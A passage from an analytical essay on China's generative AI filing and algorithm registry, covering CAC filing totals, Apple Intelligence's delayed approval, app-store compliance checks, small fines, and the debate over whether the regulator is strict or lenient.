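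These conclusions are closer than Bit Wise suggests by presenting them as essentially opposite. Zhang also calls the original requirement a licence, and counts 11 companies that received one in August 2023. She claims that the CAC relaxed the requirement from late 2023, while Sheehan describes how officials had tightened it earlier. They disagree about whether the relaxation happened, and for whom.

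Local registration probably doesn't reconcile the conflicting accounts, though it fits today's system well, where companies that borrow a model only register and those that build one wait for approval. Zhang's interviews took place before the first registrations in the CAC's count. Her sources also spoke of companies registering their security assessments, the one document that local registration leaves out.

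They may have seen an informal forerunner of the lighter route. More likely, they were describing the first stage of large-model filing, in which a company submits its assessment to the local office, before it was clear how much would follow. Later evidence counts against any general relaxation. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise between April and June 2024 described repeated rounds of testing, and the Guangzhou guide still requires approval at two levels.

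Large-model filing is therefore a licence in practice, whatever the rules call it. In the first half of 2024, Chongqing's regulator ordered several websites that had offered generative AI without assessment or filing to stop at once, according to the law firm Guantao's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*. Although one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really "fail", because it can always adjust its model and try again, the company can't launch in the meantime.

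Ordinary algorithm filing, by contrast, is still registration, and its deadline under Article 24 runs from launch. Pi and colleagues describe the whole system as "pre-market approval". That description has some practical basis, because some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app, but requiring proof of a routine filing is different from a regulator approving the product.

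Most generative tools seem to have gone through only the easy procedure, ordinary registration. The ordinary registry held roughly 5,080 generative entries by November 2025, while the CAC had counted a total of 1,183 large-model filings and local registrations by the end of that year. The lists overlap and count products differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain fully.

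### The CAC's totals

The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. Together with earlier counts they show how quickly both routes have grown:

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | None counted |
| August 2024 | About 190 | No separate figure |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
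| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The August 2024 figure is approximate because *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) puts it at 188, citing a CAC report, while an official quoted by Yicai Global (2024) said more than 190.

The CAC accepted about 20 large-model filings a month in 2024 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registrations overtook filings in those ten months, by 520 to 497. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume and might use the thorough procedure only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. The CAC may be accepting more filings because he kept that promise, but companies have also had time to learn what the testers want, and more of them may be applying.

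Recent changes have mostly extended the procedure to new products. The 133 services filed in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one human-like service. Under the 2025 standard, a model on a phone must come with a keyword library that checks its output and must keep safety logs that the phone can upload or export. Apps already on the market must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, but users cannot find out how that model did in the tests.

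A pass rate can't be calculated from these totals, because the CAC publishes successful filings but not refusals. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. That share isn't a pass rate either, because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

Even a list of refusals would be hard to interpret, since a model can go through several rounds of correction and still be approved. Better measures would be how many companies applied, how long each waited and how many gave up, but the CAC hasn't published those figures.

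## What the regulator does with the power to refuse

Because the CAC doesn't publish refusals, outsiders usually notice one only when a well-known product fails to appear. The most prominent example is Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple announced in June 2024. It reached the CAC's list in July 2026, but Chinese customers were still waiting for the public release in early December.

### Apple's wait

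Apple spent the first months looking for a local partner. Ke Yang (2026), in *苹果AI完成国内备案，千问、百度各有合作侧重*, describes reported contacts with Baidu, Alibaba and the start-up Baichuan during 2024. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed only in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company. That leaves about 17 months in which the CAC could have been the main obstacle.

Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its filing on 8 July 2026, and the CAC announced it a week later. An analyst quoted in China.org.cn's *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026) warned that filing doesn't mean an immediate launch.

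On 29 September, Apple renewed the network access licence for its folding phone, the iPhone Duo, and the industry ministry's updated records included filing numbers for three AI models, one of Apple's and two of Alibaba's. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported the filings and quoted an interview in which Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, said that Apple Intelligence had approval. In early November, AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026) reported the beta release.

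On 2 December, the public release of Apple Intelligence features in China was scheduled for later that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). iPads and Macs were awaiting separate approvals, according to the article, though Apple completed another registration on 9 November that may already cover them.

In the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence, Alibaba's Qwen replaces ChatGPT, and requests that need a data centre go to Chinese servers instead of Apple's private cloud. Ke's unnamed source expected Baidu to work on search and Siri, but this version lacks the rebuilt Siri, so Baidu may have little to do at first. Phones sold in mainland China also download a local content filter and keep the Chinese version when their owners travel abroad. Apple probably added the filter to meet the 2025 standard's rules for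 models on phones.

Apple also needs government approval for updates to the models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). If so, the CAC or another agency could delay a later version after approving the first.

### Bargaining or a slow regulator?

These dates show that Apple didn't launch until it had a listing. Techlicious' *China Clears Apple Intelligence for Launch on iPhones* attributes Chinese customers' lack of Apple Intelligence to the missing registration. The reason the listing took so long is much less clear.

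The usual explanation for the delays is politics. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several products by Apple and Alibaba had stalled at the CAC, and two people familiar with the matter blamed growing uncertainty between China and the United States. The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war* repeated the story, and 9to5Mac quoted it, but neither passage cites another source. People close to an application can easily know that it has stalled, but they are less likely to know why unless an official told them.

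Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616, and the number for one of Alibaba's older models contains 20230901. Both look like dates. If Apple's is the day its application entered the system, the filing took almost 13 months, which would fit the reports of a delay but wouldn't explain the delay.

The other companies on the July list make the political explanation less convincing. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the CAC had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones. The regulator listed seven at once, from Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. If it was still working out how to test models on phones, Apple would have had to wait regardless of relations with Washington.

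But Techlicious points out that Chinese manufacturers had sold phones with AI assistants throughout, some of them using Alibaba's and Baidu's models. They may have relied on models that had already passed. An app that only calls Alibaba's Qwen needs just local registration, but Apple had to make a full filing despite its partnership with Alibaba, probably because part of Apple's service runs on the phone.

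*Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) cites a *New York Times* report that the White House and members of Congress were also examining the deal. Apple may therefore have had reasons to move slowly that were unrelated to the CAC.

The CAC may have used Apple as a bargaining chip, but nobody has shown that it did. The argument that the agency has leverage doesn't depend on proving this. For about a year it apparently held up a flagship product of one of the world's largest companies, and it never published a decision or a reason. Meanwhile, it kept publishing notices of completed filings, which gave no sign of Apple's application. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 services that completed filing in January and February 2026.

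The delay may not have hurt Apple much. Techlicious, citing Reuters, reports that Apple's shipments in China rose 24.4 per cent in the latest quarter before the listing. A company with weaker sales, or one whose only product was a chatbot, would have had far more reason to give officials whatever they wanted.

The low number of foreign filings in Trivium's spreadsheet, which critics could also cite, would be a poor measure of refusals because it doesn't show how many foreign companies applied. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so it may have had no reason to apply.

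### App stores as inspectors

App stores, which the CAC also regulates, do some of the checking for unfiled apps. In September 2023 the CAC published a list of the first 26 stores that had filed details of their business, including those of Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Enforces New Filing Rules on Smartphone App Stores* noted that Apple's was not among them. This filing was separate from the algorithm registry, but it gave the CAC a list of companies that could enforce other rules on its behalf.

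Apple now does this more systematically. In November 2026 it added a page where developers submit their compliance documents for apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing apps. The page covers chatbots, image and video generation, and voice or face editing.

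A small developer whose photo app uses another company's model to alter faces may have to upload its agreement with that company to the app store, along with the filing information and, if the feature requires one, a security assessment. Under the law, the developer could still argue that a face editor has no "public opinion properties". That argument is harder to make to a store that sorts apps by feature, and a developer who loses it cannot launch the app. Once the store, a private company, has turned the vague legal phrase into a form, the phrase matters less in practice, but the form may well cover more apps than the law does.

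### Removals and fines

The best-known app removal is a poor example of how the registry works. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was taking down nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). Press reports identified the store as Apple's. Its notice to developers cited missing licences, including one from the industry ministry, and referred them to the rules on deep synthesis. The passage that Han Kun quotes doesn't mention algorithm filing, and the Interim Measures didn't take effect until two weeks later. The apps' reliance on ChatGPT was probably a bigger problem than any missing filing number.

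Chongqing's 2024 orders to unfiled websites are better evidence, but an order to stop is very different from a fine large enough to concern Alibaba.

The fines are small. Under Article 31 of the 2022 Provisions, a company that fails to file usually gets a warning and a deadline. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Under Article 33, they can also revoke a filing obtained with false documents, which gives companies a reason to be careful with the self-assessment.

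Fines are irrelevant to a large platform, which loses far more from a delayed launch or a suspended service. Officials have wide discretion over both. This supports the critics, because a company has less to contest when officials ask for another round of corrections than when they publish a fine.

### What riders and shoppers gained

People affected by algorithms have also gained something, most visibly from a campaign that the CAC and three other agencies ran from November 2024 to February 2025. In their notice, the agencies told delivery platforms to stop shortening delivery times in ways that lead to more accidents and traffic offences. Platforms also had to publish the rules they use to estimate times, calculate fees and plan routes. Other parts of the campaign dealt with price discrimination, manipulated rankings and feeds that confine people to a narrow range of content.

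During the campaign, Meituan promised to phase out deductions from riders' pay for late deliveries by the end of 2025. This was a substantial concession because the deductions gave riders a direct reason to run red lights. It also addressed the problem that *Renwu* had described in 2020.

The registry probably had little to do with it. The 2022 Provisions require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest whether or not they file their algorithms. Han Kun's later overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), lists filing as one of several duties, alongside the ban on unreasonable price differences and the requirement for an off switch. Officials could enforce the other duties without a registry.

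In September 2021, six months before the registry opened, Meituan published an explanation of how it estimates delivery times, under pressure from the public and from regulators other than the CAC. The CAC also didn't need a filing to learn that Meituan had a dispatching algorithm, because *Renwu* had already published so much about it.

Filings might help more with smaller platforms that officials know less about. Inspectors could also compare what a platform filed with what they find. These are reasonable arguments for keeping the registry, but they would be more persuasive if the CAC had ever explained how a filing helped it find a particular abuse.

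Court cases could also provide evidence. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an AI image site liable for pictures that infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan. The judges relied partly on the Interim Measures, because the operator had no proper channel for complaints and hadn't warned users about infringement. A duty in the surrounding rules again supported the successful claim, which was brought by a company with rights to license.

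A judgment in which a rider used Meituan's filing against it would count for much more, but no such case is widely known. Such a case would be hard to bring because the rider couldn't see the self-assessment, where any admission would be.

### Is the CAC really strict?

Angela Huyue Zhang doubts that China is a strict regulator of AI at all, which complicates the argument for both sides. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* presents the rules as tougher on paper than in practice. The Chinese state wants the industry to grow, and it also invests in AI companies and buys from them, so its regulators tend to enforce the rules leniently. Zhang thinks this gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage but creates a danger that regulators will react too late to prevent a serious accident.

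The exemption for tools without public users supports the same conclusion. An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants may never have to file it, even though a bad ranking could harm an applicant more than a chatbot's rude reply would.

Critics of the registry can answer that leniency is a form of leverage, since a company that depends on an official's tolerance has good reason to avoid annoying that official. The argument has some merit, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If both strict and lax enforcement are taken as proof of leverage, nothing the CAC does could count against the theory. The critics would need examples of companies that changed their behaviour because they feared losing favourable treatment.

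Zhang's argument is a stronger objection to seeing the registry as an accountability tool. A regulator that wants the companies it regulates to succeed may not ask them difficult questions on behalf of their users. Defenders can reply that other laws cover some of the exempt uses, but those protections are not part of the registry. China's Personal Information Protection Law, for example, gives people a useful right to demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and to refuse one made by a machine alone.

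Leniency also seems to depend on the subject, since models face a separate refusal test on politics but none on privacy. It may depend on the company as well. Apple's Chinese competitors could offer AI on their phones while Apple waited, roughly as one would expect from a regulator that favours domestic industry. But Samsung, which is also foreign, is on the same list, so this is limited evidence of favouritism.

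### Paying companies to file

Local governments have their own reasons to want more filings. Some, including Shenzhen and Shanghai's Xuhui district, reward companies for completing them. Guangzhou's industry bureau, whose job is to promote business, hosts the guide to filing.

These payments support Zhang's argument, because a government that saw filing mainly as a restraint on companies would be unlikely to pay them to complete it. A critic could say instead that the money draws companies into the system, including some whose products might not legally need to file, and gives them another reason to stay on good terms with officials.

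There is a decent case for the subsidies, because testing a model and preparing the documents costs money, and a subsidy can help a start-up do both properly. But companies receive the reward for getting a filing number, whatever the quality of the work behind it, and local authorities also gain when a company passes. The second review in Beijing limits the damage for large models, but local registration may have no such check.
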